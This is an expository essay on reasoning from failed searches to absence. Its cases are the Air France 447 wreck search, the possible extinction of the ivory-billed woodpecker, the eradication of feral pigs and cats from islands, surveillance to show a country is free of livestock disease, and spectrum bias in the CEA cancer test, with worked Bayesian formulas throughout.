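The listening search was less sensitive to this wreck than the analysts had assumed, but the reason is still uncertain. The searchers recovered only one of the beacons, and it produced no signal when the BEA connected it to a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues take this as a sign that the crash had damaged both beacons. In its report, the BEA judged the test inconclusive because the beacon had spent almost two years on the seabed. BEA investigators told a safety seminar in 2012 that some of the damage might have been chemical, and that the recorder's casing might weaken the signal in some directions. So the 80% chance of survival assumed for these beacons, or the 90% assumed for the microphone, may have been too high.

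Given what the analysts knew at the time, 77% looks reasonable, and perhaps even cautious. According to Stone's INFORMS article, the BEA's data from past crashes showed that the beacons were highly reliable and very unlikely to both fail. The analysts nevertheless gave double failure a 16% chance, which is high enough that a double failure would not be very surprising.

There is a better case that the 77% figure understated the analysts' own doubts. They were worried enough to draw a second map, but they did not lower the figure. They had judged the surface search much more harshly, giving it a 70% chance of having been ineffective, though they had better grounds for suspicion there. Searchers later recovered more than a thousand pieces of debris, some of which must have been floating somewhere during the first six days. The microphones' failure to detect anything was easier to explain, because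 the wreck could have been outside the area they covered.

The BEA's assumptions in 2009 were probably more costly. When it planned the August search, it rated the reliability of each listening device as if the beacons worked, and rated the towed microphones very good throughout the area they had searched. It then sent the sonar to a strip that the listening search had not reached. The 2010 search, which cost about €12 million, went mainly to the oceanographers' rectangle. The BEA says it allowed for dead beacons when it prepared the 2011 search, which cost about €4 million. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), the statistician A. H. Welsh points out that Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties that people choose to include. Welsh writes that the searchers would not have found the wreck if the analysts had treated the central area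 as searched and therefore empty.

If the beacons had been working and the wreck had been near the edge of the circle, trusting the microphones less and going back to the centre would have wasted a season. The case is also a biased sample. Stone notes that if the beacons had been working properly, the listening search would very probably have detected them and nobody would have needed Metron's analysis. Listening searches that work end within weeks, so analysts like Stone disproportionately see those in which something went wrong with the beacons or the microphones. To find out whether 77% was too high in general, somebody would have to count how often searchers heard beacons after crashes at sea, including the crashes where the search was short.

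## The ivory-billed woodpecker and the inference of extinction

Searchers knew that the wreck of Flight 447 existed, but the ivory-billed woodpecker may be extinct. A search that finds no birds raises the probability that the species is extinct by the same factor as the probability that it survives in an unsearched forest. In the formulas, the problem now corresponds to a surviving bird, and a clean result to a search that finds none.

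The ivory-billed woodpecker, the largest woodpecker in the United States, lived in old swamp forests in the Southeast. Loggers cut down most of its habitat, and collectors shot many of the birds. The last sighting that ornithologists generally accept was in Louisiana in April 1944, but people kept reporting the bird. In 2004 and 2005, observers in Bayou DeView, an Arkansas swamp, reported several sightings and made sound recordings and a video. Fitzpatrick and colleagues announced in the journal *Science* that the species had survived. Other ornithologists thought the video showed a pileated woodpecker, a large species that is common there.

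The reports set off one of the largest searches ever made for a bird. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2021), in *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Removal of 23 Extinct Species*, describes teams that watched, listened, played recordings and flew over the Arkansas forest in helicopters, while others spent five years searching the rest of the bird's former range. One search of two swamps in Louisiana and Florida took about 1,500 hours by kayak and produced three video clips, all too blurred to show whether the bird was an ivory-bill. No searcher has obtained a clear photograph, a specimen or a fresh feather.

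The agency therefore proposed in 2021 to declare the woodpecker extinct, along with 22 other species. In *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Removal of 21 Species* (2023), it declared 21 of them extinct but put off a decision on the woodpecker, citing "substantial disagreement among scientists" about the data. One of the dissenters, Steven Latta of the National Aviary in Pittsburgh, told the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that he had seen an ivory-bill in person. The woodpecker's status still seems unresolved. Philipp (2026), in *Declaring a Bird Extinct*, lists a bird last recorded in 1944, evidently this one, among four that no authority had declared extinct by October 2026. BirdLife International's *Ivory-billed Woodpecker Campephilus principalis* classes it as critically endangered and puts the population at 1 to 49 adults, if there are any.

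### Repeated visits

Ecologists have two main ways of judging whether a missing species is extinct. They can ask how likely the searches were to find it, or whether the gap since the last sighting is surprisingly long.

The occupancy model is the standard tool for estimating how widespread a species is when surveys can miss it. Ecologists visit many plots of forest several times each and note whether they detect the species. Let ψ be the share of plots where it lives and p the chance of detecting it on one visit to such a plot. The probability of detecting it at a plot on the first of three visits and missing it on the other two is ψp(1 − p)². The probability of K empty visits to a plot is ψ(1 − p)^K + (1 − ψ), because the species may have been there and been missed every time, or may have been absent. The ecologists then find the values of ψ and p that best fit all the records. Most of the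 information about p comes from plots where they detected the species at least once, because if it stayed there all season, every empty visit to those plots was a miss.

For a plot where all K visits were empty, the probability that the species is there after all is

posterior = ψ(1 − p)^K / [ψ(1 − p)^K + 1 − ψ]

If the prior probability that the woodpecker is present is 50%, and each visit has a 30% chance of detecting it when it is present, then five visits without a detection lower the probability to about 14%, and ten lower it to 2.7%. The formula is the same as for the termite dog with a known sensitivity, and it fails in the same way if some birds are much harder to detect than others.

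The method works well for birds that people can still find. Vernasco (2026), in *Passive acoustic monitoring reveals the limited distribution of an indicator species*, put sound recorders at 227 sites in the mountains of the northwestern United States to look for the white-headed woodpecker. The recorders ran for a little over four weeks on average, and each week they had a 71% chance of detecting the bird at an occupied site. Four silent weeks at an occupied site would therefore happen less than 1% of the time. The recorders detected the bird at 7.5% of the sites, and the model's estimate of the true share was 8%.

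The ivory-bill has no plots with detections from which to estimate p, the chance of detecting the bird on a visit to a plot where it is present. Records with no detections are perfectly consistent with the bird being absent and with its being everywhere but undetectable. Any value for p therefore has to come from another species or from old descriptions.

### Two winters in Arkansas

Scott, Ramsey and colleagues (2008), in *When is an "Extinct" Species Really Extinct?*, based their estimate of the chance of detecting an ivory-bill on the pileated woodpecker. They analysed two winters of searching in two tracts of Arkansas forest, Bayou de View and White River, totalling 29,200 hectares. They assumed that searchers would see an ivory-bill within 25 m of the lines they walked, or within 50 m of the points where they stood and watched. On that basis, the searchers effectively covered about half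 of each tract each winter. They would have had a roughly 75% chance of seeing a lone bird in at least one of the two winters, and about a 95% chance for a pair.

The results were surprisingly inconclusive. Starting from a 50% chance that the woodpecker was extinct in each tract, the paper arrives at 70% in Bayou de View and 75% in White River. The reason is the prior for the number of birds. Scott and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare things. With a 50% chance of no birds, it implies that if any birds remain, there is a 69% chance that there is only one. The calculation then simplifies to

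probability of extinction after the search = Q^(1 − c)

where Q is the probability of extinction before the search and c is the chance of finding a lone bird. If c is 75%, the result is 84%. The published 70% and 75% correspond to a c of between 50% and 60%, so they seem to count only one winter's searching. Even so, 84% is not much for two winters of work by trained observers. To get from 50% to 95%, the searchers would have needed a 93% chance of finding a lone bird.

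Scott and colleagues also consider birds that keep to a tenth of a tract. They assume that this makes each bird ten times harder to find, and with a slightly different prior the probability of extinction then reaches only 55%. That assumption looks too pessimistic. If searchers spread their effort evenly over a tract, a bird that stays in one corner is on average about as likely to be near them as a bird that roams. But several birds in the same corner are likely to be missed together, as the two beacons on Flight 447 could fail together.

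The choice between seeing and hearing matters more. Ivory-bills could be heard from much farther away than they could be seen, and Scott and colleagues note that with hearing distances the search would almost certainly have detected even a lone bird. But the searchers recorded sounds that might have been ivory-bills, including the double knock that the species makes on wood. Other ornithologists pointed out that flocks of ducks can make a similar noise. Anyone who counts hearing as part of the search therefore has to decide what made those sounds. If it was ducks, a very sensitive search found nothing. Excluding sounds because they are too easily confused leaves only the much weaker visual search.

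The two tracts also made up only about 12% of the Arkansas study area, and a far smaller share of the Southeast. For the whole study area, the paper estimates that the search had a 12% chance of detecting the species if one bird lived there, 49% if five did and 74% if ten did. These figures seem to assume that the search would have detected any bird in the tracts. With the 75% sensitivity given above, the chance would be about 9% for one bird and about 63% for ten. But the searchers had picked the tracts because of recent reports and good habitat, so a bird was more likely to be there than in an average 12% of the forest. By the time the Arkansas search ended in 2009, the searchers had added other methods and several more seasons. Two of the searchers, Rohrbaugh and Lammertink, later concluded that few ivory-bills, if any, could have escaped detection in the area.

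### The gap since the last record

The second family of methods needs no survey. In *Inferring Extinction from Sighting Data* (1993), the statistician Andrew Solow proposed a test that uses only the dates of sightings. Suppose people record a bird ten times in the first 40 years of a 60-year period and never in the last 20. If the bird is still there and people see it at a constant average rate, each sighting is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 60 years, so it has a 40/60 chance of falling in the first 40. The chance that all ten do is

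(time of last sighting ÷ length of record)^n = (40/60)^10 = 1.7%

(If the record begins with a sighting, n excludes that sighting.) The 1.7% is the probability of going this long without a sighting if the bird survives, so it corresponds to a miss probability rather than a posterior probability of survival.

The test gives an absurdly strong result for the ivory-bill. *Uncertain sightings and the extinction of the Ivory-billed Woodpecker* (Solow et al., 2012) uses a record from 1897 to 2010 with 39 certain sightings. If the last of these was in 1944, the test puts the chance of no further certain sightings by 2010, had the species survived, at less than one in a hundred trillion.

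The test's weak point is its assumption that the sighting rate stayed constant. The 39 early sightings, almost one a year for 47 years, come from a time when there were more birds and collectors were hunting them. If the few birds left after 1944 produced an average of one certain sighting a century, the chance of 66 years without any would be a little over 50%. In effect, the test estimates how often birdwatchers record a fairly common bird and then applies that rate to an extremely rare one.

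The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service warns that sighting dates can mislead when too few qualified people have searched, and it describes two cases from Hawaii. Naturalists last credibly recorded the Kauai nukupuu in 1899, and a calculation based on sighting dates gives 95% confidence that it was extinct by 1906. Its relative on the same island, the Kauai akialoa, also went unrecorded for decades, but people saw it again in the 1960s and collected a specimen. A test of the akialoa's sighting record in the 1950s would probably have indicated that it was extinct.

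*Non homogeneous Poisson process* describes a later model that allows the rate of sightings to rise or fall over time, and the model's results also indicate that the ivory-bill is extinct.

Gotelli and colleagues (2011) extrapolated from museum specimens instead of sightings, using the collection dates of 239 ivory-bills shot between 1853 and 1932. They put the probability that the species still existed in 2011 below 6.4 × 10^−5, or about one in 16,000, and dated its extinction to 1980 at the latest. Nobody disputes what the specimens are, but the extrapolation covers 79 years and works only if the number of birds collected is a good guide to the number alive. Collectors may also have stopped because laws, fashions or museums' needs changed. The species certainly outlived the collecting, since the 1944 sighting came 12 years after the last specimen.

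Gotelli and colleagues combined this with a stopping rule for searches, based on the other birds searchers count along the way. Searchers who have seen many species only once have probably missed others, and their list is probably complete once they have seen every species several times. On the Congaree River in South Carolina, searchers had counted about 15,500 birds of 56 species and had seen every species more than once, so further searching was unlikely to add a species. By the same method, one to three species might still have been missing from the lists at three other sites.

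With this rule, no one has to guess how detectable an ivory-bill is, but the rule does assume that the bird resembles the other species on the list. A species that flees from people, or a lone bird with a huge home range, could be present but missing from a list that looks complete. Counting more cardinals and wrens would do little to rule that out.

### Doubtful sightings

The test with 39 certain sightings leaves out everything reported since 1944. Solow and colleagues also had 29 uncertain sightings, which their 2012 model treats as a mixture of genuine and mistaken ones. The model estimates the proportion that are genuine from the record itself, starting with almost no assumption about how reliable the reports are. Under this model, the record is about four times as probable if the woodpecker was extinct by 2010 as if it was not. Someone who had given the bird a 50% chance of survival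 would lower that to 20%, and someone who had given it 10% would lower that to 2.7%.

Adding 29 doubtful reports weakens the case for extinction from near-certainty to moderately strong evidence. This happens because, if each report independently had a 5% chance of being genuine, there would be a 77% chance that at least one was. But the reports are not independent. If the last ivory-bill died in 1950, every report since then is a mistake, however many there are and however sincere the observers. People will keep reporting a famous bird with a common lookalike whether or not it exists, and publicity will prompt more reports.

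The number of reports is therefore weak evidence, and a better test is whether they differ from what pileated woodpeckers alone would produce. The lack of clear photographs counts against the reports. If a genuine encounter has a 10% chance of producing a clear photograph or other physical proof, then 29 genuine encounters would have less than a 5% chance of producing none. The chance per encounter was presumably much lower in 1950 than it is now that most people carry a camera, so the lack of proof in recent years is stronger evidence than the same lack would have been then.

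All of the uncertain sightings in the record come after the last certain one. Solow and Beet (2014), in *On uncertain sightings and inference about extinction*, consider this an artefact. Presumably people also made doubtful reports before 1944, but nobody collected them while there were certain ones. Without those early reports, it is hard to know how often people mistakenly report ivory-bills in an ordinary year. Solow and Beet extended the model to allow certain and uncertain sightings to overlap in time.

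### Why the results differ

Biologists often assume that a very small population will die out unless it grows. In *Evaluating the Small Population Paradigm for Rare Large-Bodied Woodpeckers*, Mattsson, Mordecai and colleagues (2008) simulated woodpecker populations with different starting sizes and with birth and survival rates that seemed plausible for related species. According to the University of Georgia's *Hope that they're still out there*, as few as five breeding pairs could have kept the ivory-billed woodpecker going to the present.

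| Study | Evidence | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gotelli and colleagues | 239 specimens, 1853–1932 | Probability of survival in 2011 below 0.0064% | Collecting kept pace with the number of birds |
| Solow and colleagues | 39 certain and 29 uncertain sightings, 1897–2010 | Record four times as probable if the bird is extinct | The record can show how reliable the doubtful sightings are |
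| Scott and colleagues | Two winters of searching in two tracts | Probability of local extinction up from 50% to 70–75% | Ivory-bills are about as easy to see as pileated woodpeckers |
| Mattsson and colleagues | Simulated populations | Five pairs could have lasted | Ivory-bills breed and survive like their relatives |

These results conflict less than they appear to. Scott and colleagues give a probability for two pieces of forest in Arkansas, while Gotelli and colleagues give one for the whole Southeast. The simulations show only that a small population could have lasted if there was one, which does not make survival likely. They affect the prior but don't measure the chance that anyone would have noticed the birds.

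The two studies that leave the most room for survival are hard to combine into a case for it. The doubt remaining after the Arkansas search is almost entirely about whether it missed one or two birds. But a species cannot last from 1944 to 2006 as one or two birds, and the population that lasts in the simulations has at least ten. If ten birds had been living in the searched tracts, each with an independent 25% chance of being missed, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in a million. Even if they lived close together and were often missed together, the search should have had a good chance of finding them. A lone survivor is possible, but only if the population lasted for 60 years and then fell to its last bird just when the search began.

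So a surviving population would most likely have been somewhere else, and there was plenty of room for one. The Atchafalaya Swamp in Louisiana alone covers 536,000 hectares, more than twice the Arkansas study area. Searchers visited about 30 other areas between 2007 and 2011 without finding the bird. This makes survival even less likely, but how much less is hard to estimate without knowing how much ground they effectively covered.

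The woodpecker is probably extinct. But one in 16,000 is too low as an overall probability of survival, because it leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that collecting was a poor guide to the number of birds, and that in that case the species had a 10% chance of surviving. The probability of survival is then at least 0.1%, about 16 times the published limit, and more specimens of the same kind would not lower that minimum.

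### Two ways of being wrong

People who doubt an extinction can point to many species that were later found alive. Bermuda petrels were thought to be extinct by 1621, but people found a small colony in 1951. The black-browed babbler of Borneo reappeared in 2020 after about 170 years. Shorter absences are common. For example, Good Good Good's *'Lost' bird reappears in West Africa's forests after more than a decade* (2026) describes a Ghana cuckooshrike that researchers saw in June 2026, 13 years after the previous sighting.

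Such stories are poor evidence of how often extinction claims are wrong, because nobody writes about the species that stay missing. Fisher and Blomberg (2011) counted both rediscovered and still-missing species in *Correlates of rediscovery and the detectability of extinction in mammals*. Of 187 mammals that had gone missing since 1500, 67, or 36%, had been rediscovered. Species that had lost their habitat were especially likely to be wrongly presumed extinct, while those hit by introduced predators or disease were more often really gone. The ivory-bill also lost habitat, which is a reason not to start from too low a chance of survival.

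But 36% would be much too high as a posterior for the woodpecker. Many missing species are small and live in remote places, and few people have looked for them. The ivory-bill is half a metre long with large white patches on its wings, and thousands of people would love to find it. Fisher and Blomberg recommend looking for little-known mammals with large ranges, which are more likely to turn up than famous ones that people have already searched for many times.

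Conservationists call a premature declaration of extinction the Romeo error, after Shakespeare's Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Under American law, a species and its habitat lose protection when the government declares the species extinct, so the mistake can wipe out the last survivors. The opposite mistake, treating an extinct species as living, takes money and attention that could go to species that certainly exist. But Scott and colleagues point out that the search for the ivory-bill encouraged conservation across the Southeast, where other species benefit from the same forests.

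How sure people should be before declaring a species extinct depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly giving up on a species is k times as bad as wrongly keeping it on the list, a declaration makes sense once the probability of survival falls below 1/(1 + k). Requiring 95% confidence in extinction amounts to treating the first mistake as 19 times as bad as the second. Scott and colleagues think the standard should perhaps be higher. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main global list of threatened species, requires "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died" but doesn't set a numerical threshold. Philipp found 13 birds with both a documented last record and an official declaration, and the median gap between the two was 36 years.

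Officials can move faster when they know more about the last survivors. In 2023 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service declared 21 species extinct, including the po'ouli, a small dark honeycreeper from the Hawaiian island of Maui that was last seen in 2004. One reviewer objected that the bird moves quietly through dense vegetation and that even experienced observers can miss it. Another objection was that standard bird counts detect it poorly. The agency accepted the second objection and relied on other evidence. Between 1995 and 1997, researchers searched the bird's historical range thoroughly and recorded 81 sightings, all of the same five individuals. By 1997 they could find only three. From 2006 to 2011, trained fieldworkers spent thousands of hours in the area where the species was last seen, mostly while working on another rare bird, and never came across a po'ouli.

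The po'ouli was probably much harder to detect on any one visit than an ivory-bill would be. But researchers knew roughly how many were left and where they lived, and people who could recognise the bird kept going back for years. After 1944, nobody had a comparable count of the remaining ivory-bills or knew which forest to return to.

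## Declaring pests and livestock diseases absent

Hunters who clear an island of pigs can record every kill and the effort it took, then use those records to estimate how likely they would be to find a survivor. Officials who certify that a country is free of a livestock disease have no such records, so they calculate the sensitivity of their surveillance from the number of animals they test and the quality of each test.

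### The last pig on Santa Cruz Island

In 2005 the two owners of Santa Cruz Island, off California, hired a New Zealand company to remove its feral pigs, which were destroying the native vegetation. According to High Country News' *Island's pig problem pits animal rights activists against conservationists*, the company would receive its $3.9 million only if it removed every pig by 2007. The NZ Herald reported that it had come to kill about 2,000 pigs but killed 5,036, the last on 5 July 2006. After that, nobody could find another. The pigs may have been gone or, as *Facing the dilemma at eradication's end* points out, the remaining ones may have become better at escaping detection.

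Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison (2009), in *Quantifying eradication success*, estimated the chance of detecting a pig from hunting records. They used a catch-effort model, which relies on catches falling as fewer pigs remain. Suppose hunters kill 20 pigs in one week and 10 the next, with the same effort. If every pig has the same chance of being killed each week, the population must have halved in the first week. That chance is therefore 50%, and the population fell from 40 pigs to 10 over the two weeks. With records from many weeks of varying effort, the model gives a curve that links the amount of searching to the chance of finding a single pig.

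The researchers then used Bayes' theorem to work out how much searching without a detection would justify declaring success. The answer depended heavily on how confident people already were that the pigs were gone, unless the searchers covered at least 30 km per square kilometre from the air or 38 km on the ground. For the whole island, that would mean flying about 7,500 km or walking about 9,500 km. Presumably, searchers who had done that much would almost certainly have found any remaining pig, so optimists and pessimists would make the same decision.

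### When to stop looking for cats

The same method gave more detailed figures for feral cats on San Nicolas, another Californian island. Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues (2010), in *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*, estimated that between one and four cats remained in April 2010, after 57 had been removed. The most likely number was one, a cat that the cameras had already photographed. A second cat was found in June, which was consistent with the model's estimate of a 25% chance that at least two remained.

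After both cats were removed, the managers had to decide how long to keep searching. Someone who began with no opinion about whether any cats remained could be 95% confident that none did after searching 45 km without finding tracks or other signs, and 99% confident after 55 km.

Ramsey and colleagues also calculated how much searching would minimise the total expected cost:

expected cost = cost of searching + probability that cats remain × cost of wrongly declaring success

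Stopping too late wastes money on searching an island without cats, but stopping too early means repeating the whole project, at an estimated $1.4 million. Since a kilometre of searching cost about $76, the cheapest plan was to search 75 km, 20 km more than the 99% rule requires. The extra 20 km cost about $1,500, which is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a mistaken declaration by at least 0.11 percentage points.

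More generally, if the next kilometre has a chance h of revealing a cat that is still there, it is worth searching as long as

probability that cats remain > cost per kilometre / (h × cost of a mistake)

With h at 5%, the threshold on San Nicolas would be about 0.1%. If a mistake cost only $14,000, the threshold would be about 11%, and searching for 99% confidence would be a waste of money. The $1.4 million estimate for the cost of a mistake is probably too low, because it leaves out the native animals that surviving cats would eat in the meantime. The managers eventually searched 270 km and logged 3,294 camera-nights without finding any sign of a cat. The searching beyond 75 km cost about $15,000, or 1% of the price of starting again.

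Cameras would give 99% confidence for even less money, about $730 for 427 clean camera-nights at $1.70 each. That figure relies on a sensitivity estimate from photographs of what the researchers judged to be a single cat, and another cat might have been better at avoiding the cameras.

### Survivors that avoid the hunters

Catch-effort models can badly underestimate how many animals are left if some are much harder to catch than others. Suppose that 90 of 100 pigs each have a 50% chance of being killed in a week, while the other 10 are wary and have a 5% chance. After ten weeks, the hunters will be killing only about one pig every three weeks. A model that treats all pigs alike would estimate that hardly any are left, when about six remain, nearly all of them wary.

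Ramsey and Will (2012), in *Framework for undertaking eradication programs on insular populations of vertebrate pests*, therefore recommend running a second detection method alongside the main removal method. On Kangaroo Island in South Australia, feral pig hunters used helicopters, traps, bait and dogs, along with 500 cameras and an AI system that helped check the images. According to *Feral Pig Eradication Program on KI*, a page by the state's primary industries department (PIRSA), the programme found five more females after removing 878 pigs, and culled the last three in March 2024. Dissection showed that none had given birth, so they had left no young behind.

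People who remove pests can also test their methods on marked animals. If they release 20 collared pigs and a search team that doesn't know where the pigs are finds 15, the team's sensitivity is about 75%, with a 95% range of 51% to 91%. This resembles hiding vials of termites for the sniffer dog, except that the pigs move around and hide as wild pigs do. Marked animals can also lead searchers to unmarked ones. When managers later removed wild turkeys from Santa Cruz Island, they sterilised 24, fitted them with radio transmitters and released them. The last ten unmarked turkeys that the team shot were with marked ones. But a marked animal has already been caught once, so it may be easier to find than one that has avoided every trap.

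The model also assumes that no animals arrive or are born during the hunt. This is reasonable for an island that hunters have fenced into sections, but harder to defend for the Hawaiian preserves that Barron, Anderson and Parkes (2011) studied in *Evaluation of feral pig removal in Hawaiian preserves*.

### Design prevalence

One infected cow in a country with a million cattle is almost impossible to find by sampling. Vets therefore choose a design prevalence, the level of infection that the survey is meant to detect. If a share P of the animals has the disease and the test has sensitivity s, a randomly chosen animal has a chance sP of testing positive. The chance that a survey of n animals finds at least one case is then

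1 − (1 − sP)^n

With 300 animals and a design prevalence of 1%, the survey has about a 91% chance of detecting the disease if the test has a sensitivity of 0.8, and about 70% if it has a sensitivity of 0.4. Testing 600 animals with the less sensitive test would raise the chance back to 91%, unless the test consistently misses certain infections, such as early ones.

The survey is also much less likely to detect the disease below its design prevalence. If only 0.1% of the animals have the disease, a survey using the better test has a 21% chance of finding it. This matters less for diseases that spread quickly, because they tend either to die out or to become common enough to detect, whereas a lone woodpecker doesn't become easier to find.

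A legal limit sometimes guides the choice of design prevalence. A country keeps its official status as free of bovine brucellosis only if at least 99.8% of its cattle herds are free of the disease. *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* therefore uses design prevalences of 0.1% of herds and below, to leave a safety margin. For scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, the European Union dropped the concept of a disease-free country in 2013 and now recognises only a "negligible risk", as *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains.

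### Infected animals in clusters

The formula assumes each animal in the sample has an independent chance of being infected, but contagious diseases cluster in herds. Suppose a region has 100 herds of 100 cattle, and half of the animals in two of the herds are infected. The overall prevalence is 1%, so the formula gives a 91% chance of detection for a sample of 300 animals and a test with a sensitivity of 0.8. If the vets save on travel by testing every animal in three random herds, the real chance is 6%, because they will probably choose three healthy herds. If they test three animals in each of the 100 herds, the chance is about 95%.

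*A scenario tree evaluation of G. salaris* (2023) also found, for a parasite of farmed fish, that sampling more ponds raised confidence more than sampling more fish from each pond. The usual remedy is to set two design prevalences, one for the share of herds infected and one for the share of animals infected within those herds. The European Food Safety Authority did this for Swedish deer farms in *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*. If three of 109 farms had the disease, surveillance had a 13% chance of detecting it when 1% of the deer on those farms were infected, and a 43% chance when 5% were.

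### Scenario trees

Most surveillance relies on sources other than random surveys, such as farmers reporting sick animals, slaughterhouses inspecting carcasses and hunters sending in foxes, all with different chances of finding a disease. Martin, Cameron and Greiner showed how to combine such sources in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (2007). Their method, the scenario tree, divides the population into groups with different risks and follows an infected individual through every step needed for detection. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding the products for the branches that end in detection gives the chance that a randomly chosen individual reveals the disease. This chance replaces sP in the formula.

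*An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) applied the method to polio in Australia, where doctors are supposed to report every child with sudden paralysis. If one person in 100,000 were infected, there would be about 40 infected children under 15. On average, fewer than 1% of infected children become paralysed. Doctors would then have to report the case and collect two stool samples in time, but they had collected both samples in time for only 29% of reported cases. The laboratory test finds the virus 97% of the time, but so few cases reach the laboratory that the system has only an 8.2% chance per month of detecting polio.

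A large number of inspections can therefore provide very little evidence of absence. Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species to estimate the probability*, searched records from Sweden, Finland and Norway for the fox tapeworm, which can cause a deadly disease in people. In 2009 Swedes inspected the meat of 47,310 wild boars and tested 305 foxes. Inspecting the boars gave only a 3% chance of detecting the parasite, because few boars would be infected and the laypeople who usually inspect them would rarely recognise the signs. Testing the foxes gave a chance of roughly 90%, by the formula above.

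Wahlström and colleagues put the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite at the end of 2009 at 99%. Changing the prior probability of infection from 50% to 20% did not change this figure, because ten years of clean results outweighed it. But lowering the design prevalence in foxes from 1% to 0.05% reduced it to 54%. The researchers acknowledged that the parasite might already be present below the design prevalence. Sweden found its first infected fox in early 2011, at about the time the paper appeared. One infected fox does not refute the 99%, which was the probability that fewer than 1% of foxes were infected, but anyone who read it as the probability that no foxes were infected would have been far too confident.

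### How a clean result ages

A disease can arrive the day after a survey. If r is the probability of infection after this year's clean result, and i is the chance that the disease arrives and becomes established before the next survey, the prior for next year is

r + i − ri

Suppose officials start with a 50% probability of infection, run a yearly survey with a 91% chance of detecting it, and face a 2% annual risk of introduction. The first clean survey lowers the probability to 8.2%. By the next survey it has risen to 10%, and a second clean result lowers it to 1%. After several years of clean surveys, the probability alternates between 2.2% just before each survey and 0.2% just after. If the officials then stop testing, it rises to about 18% over ten years.

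The upper end of this cycle is i divided by the sensitivity of the whole survey, and no number of clean surveys can lower it. For Australian polio, Watkins and colleagues assumed a 0.28% monthly risk of introduction, so the probability of infection before each month's result could not fall below about 3.3%. They estimated 96.9% confidence that the country was free of infection after five years of clean results and 97.8% after twenty. Unlike a blind spot, this limit falls if the same kind of surveillance improves. If doctors met the World Health Organization's targets for reporting and stool samples, the monthly sensitivity would rise to 24% and the limit would fall to about 1.2%. Stricter border controls would also lower it.

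### Salmonella in laying hens

All of these calculations need a value for the test's sensitivity, which can depend on how long the infection has been there. Ranta, Mikkelä and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian risk assessment for Salmonella in egg laying flocks*, modelled 900 flocks of hens, based on Finnish and Swedish control programmes, with four clean tests each. In a newly infected flock, it takes two to four weeks for the bacteria to reach enough hens for reliable detection. The chance of detection then peaks at about 95%, but it may fall again as hens recover or shed fewer bacteria. Nobody knows how soon this happens, so the researchers compared two extreme assumptions:

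| Test | Sensitivity if it never declines | Highest plausible share of infected flocks | Sensitivity if it declines after three weeks at its peak | Highest plausible share of infected flocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 0.28% | 64% | 0.34% |
| Second | 88% | 0.17% | 42% | 0.35% |
| Third | 89% | 0.15% | 26% | 0.54% |
| Fourth | 89% | 0.15% | 18% | 0.75% |

The shares are the upper ends of 95% ranges. If sensitivity declines with time since infection, the later tests are less likely to detect an infected flock, because it may have been infected for months. Even so, the upper end stays below 1% because there were so many flocks.

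As with the ivory-bill, clean results alone cannot show which assumption about sensitivity is right. When Ranta and colleagues tried to estimate sensitivity and the share of infected flocks together, the calculation gave no stable answer. They suggest comparing the routine test with a more effective one. They also cite a study of vaccinated flocks in which the usual samples of droppings and dust revealed no *Salmonella*, but a closer examination that included the hens' intestines found it in 26% of the flocks.

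## Medical tests whose sensitivity was measured on the wrong patients

Nobody knew how the sensitivity of the hens' *Salmonella* tests changes as an infection ages, but doctors usually have a measured sensitivity for the tests they use. However, the researchers who measured it may have chosen patients who were easier to diagnose than the ones doctors go on to test, which makes a clean result less reassuring than it seems. Epidemiologists call this error spectrum bias, after the spectrum from mild to severe disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either clearly pregnant or a friend who clearly isn't, so the results reveal little about how well the test works in the first days of pregnancy.

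### A blood test for bowel cancer

In 1965 Gold and Freedman, two researchers in Montreal, found a substance in bowel tumours and the gut of human fetuses that seemed to be missing from normal adult tissue. They named it carcinoembryonic antigen, or CEA, and by 1969 their group could measure it in blood. According to *Foetal antigens and their role in the diagnosis and clinical management* (Laurence and Neville, 1972), all but one of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum had raised levels, while people with non-cancerous diseases tested negative. Gold concluded in 1971 that the test was suitable for screening. If the test had a sensitivity of 35/36, or 97%, and gave no false alarms, a clean result would lower a person's probability of bowel cancer from 1% to 0.03%.

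Other laboratories missed many more cancers. In *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*, LeBel, Deodhar and Brown used reagents from Gold and detected 65% of bowel cancers, then 82% after improving the method. Laurence and Neville pooled results from four groups and found that the test had detected cancer in 73% of 316 patients. Only 45% of patients whose colon cancer had not yet spread had raised antigen levels. Doctors had already found even these tumours in some other way, so the test might well miss more of the tumours that screening is supposed to find. Laurence and Neville judged it not worth using for screening.

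Later figures show the same pattern. The Dukes stages run from A (confined to the bowel wall) to D (spread to other organs). The first column of percentages comes from Patient.info's *Carcinoembryonic antigen* and the second from *Preoperative serum levels of CEA and CA 242 in colorectal cancer*.

| Dukes stage | Patients with raised CEA (Patient.info) | Patients with raised CEA (*Preoperative serum levels*) |
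|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | – |
| B | 25% | 32% |
| C | 45% | 38% |
| D | 65% | 77% |

A negative result from a test with 45% sensitivity would lower a 1% probability of cancer to 0.55%. With 3% sensitivity, it would lower the probability only to 0.97%, a change that hardly justifies taking a blood sample. Yet a screening programme could do the most good at stage A.

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed studies to find out why so many tests that looked promising at first had proved valueless. One reason was that researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Another was that the people who interpreted the test and those who made the diagnosis had not worked independently. CEA became the standard example of the first problem, because patients in the early studies mostly had extensive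 cancer, while those in later studies often had smaller tumours.

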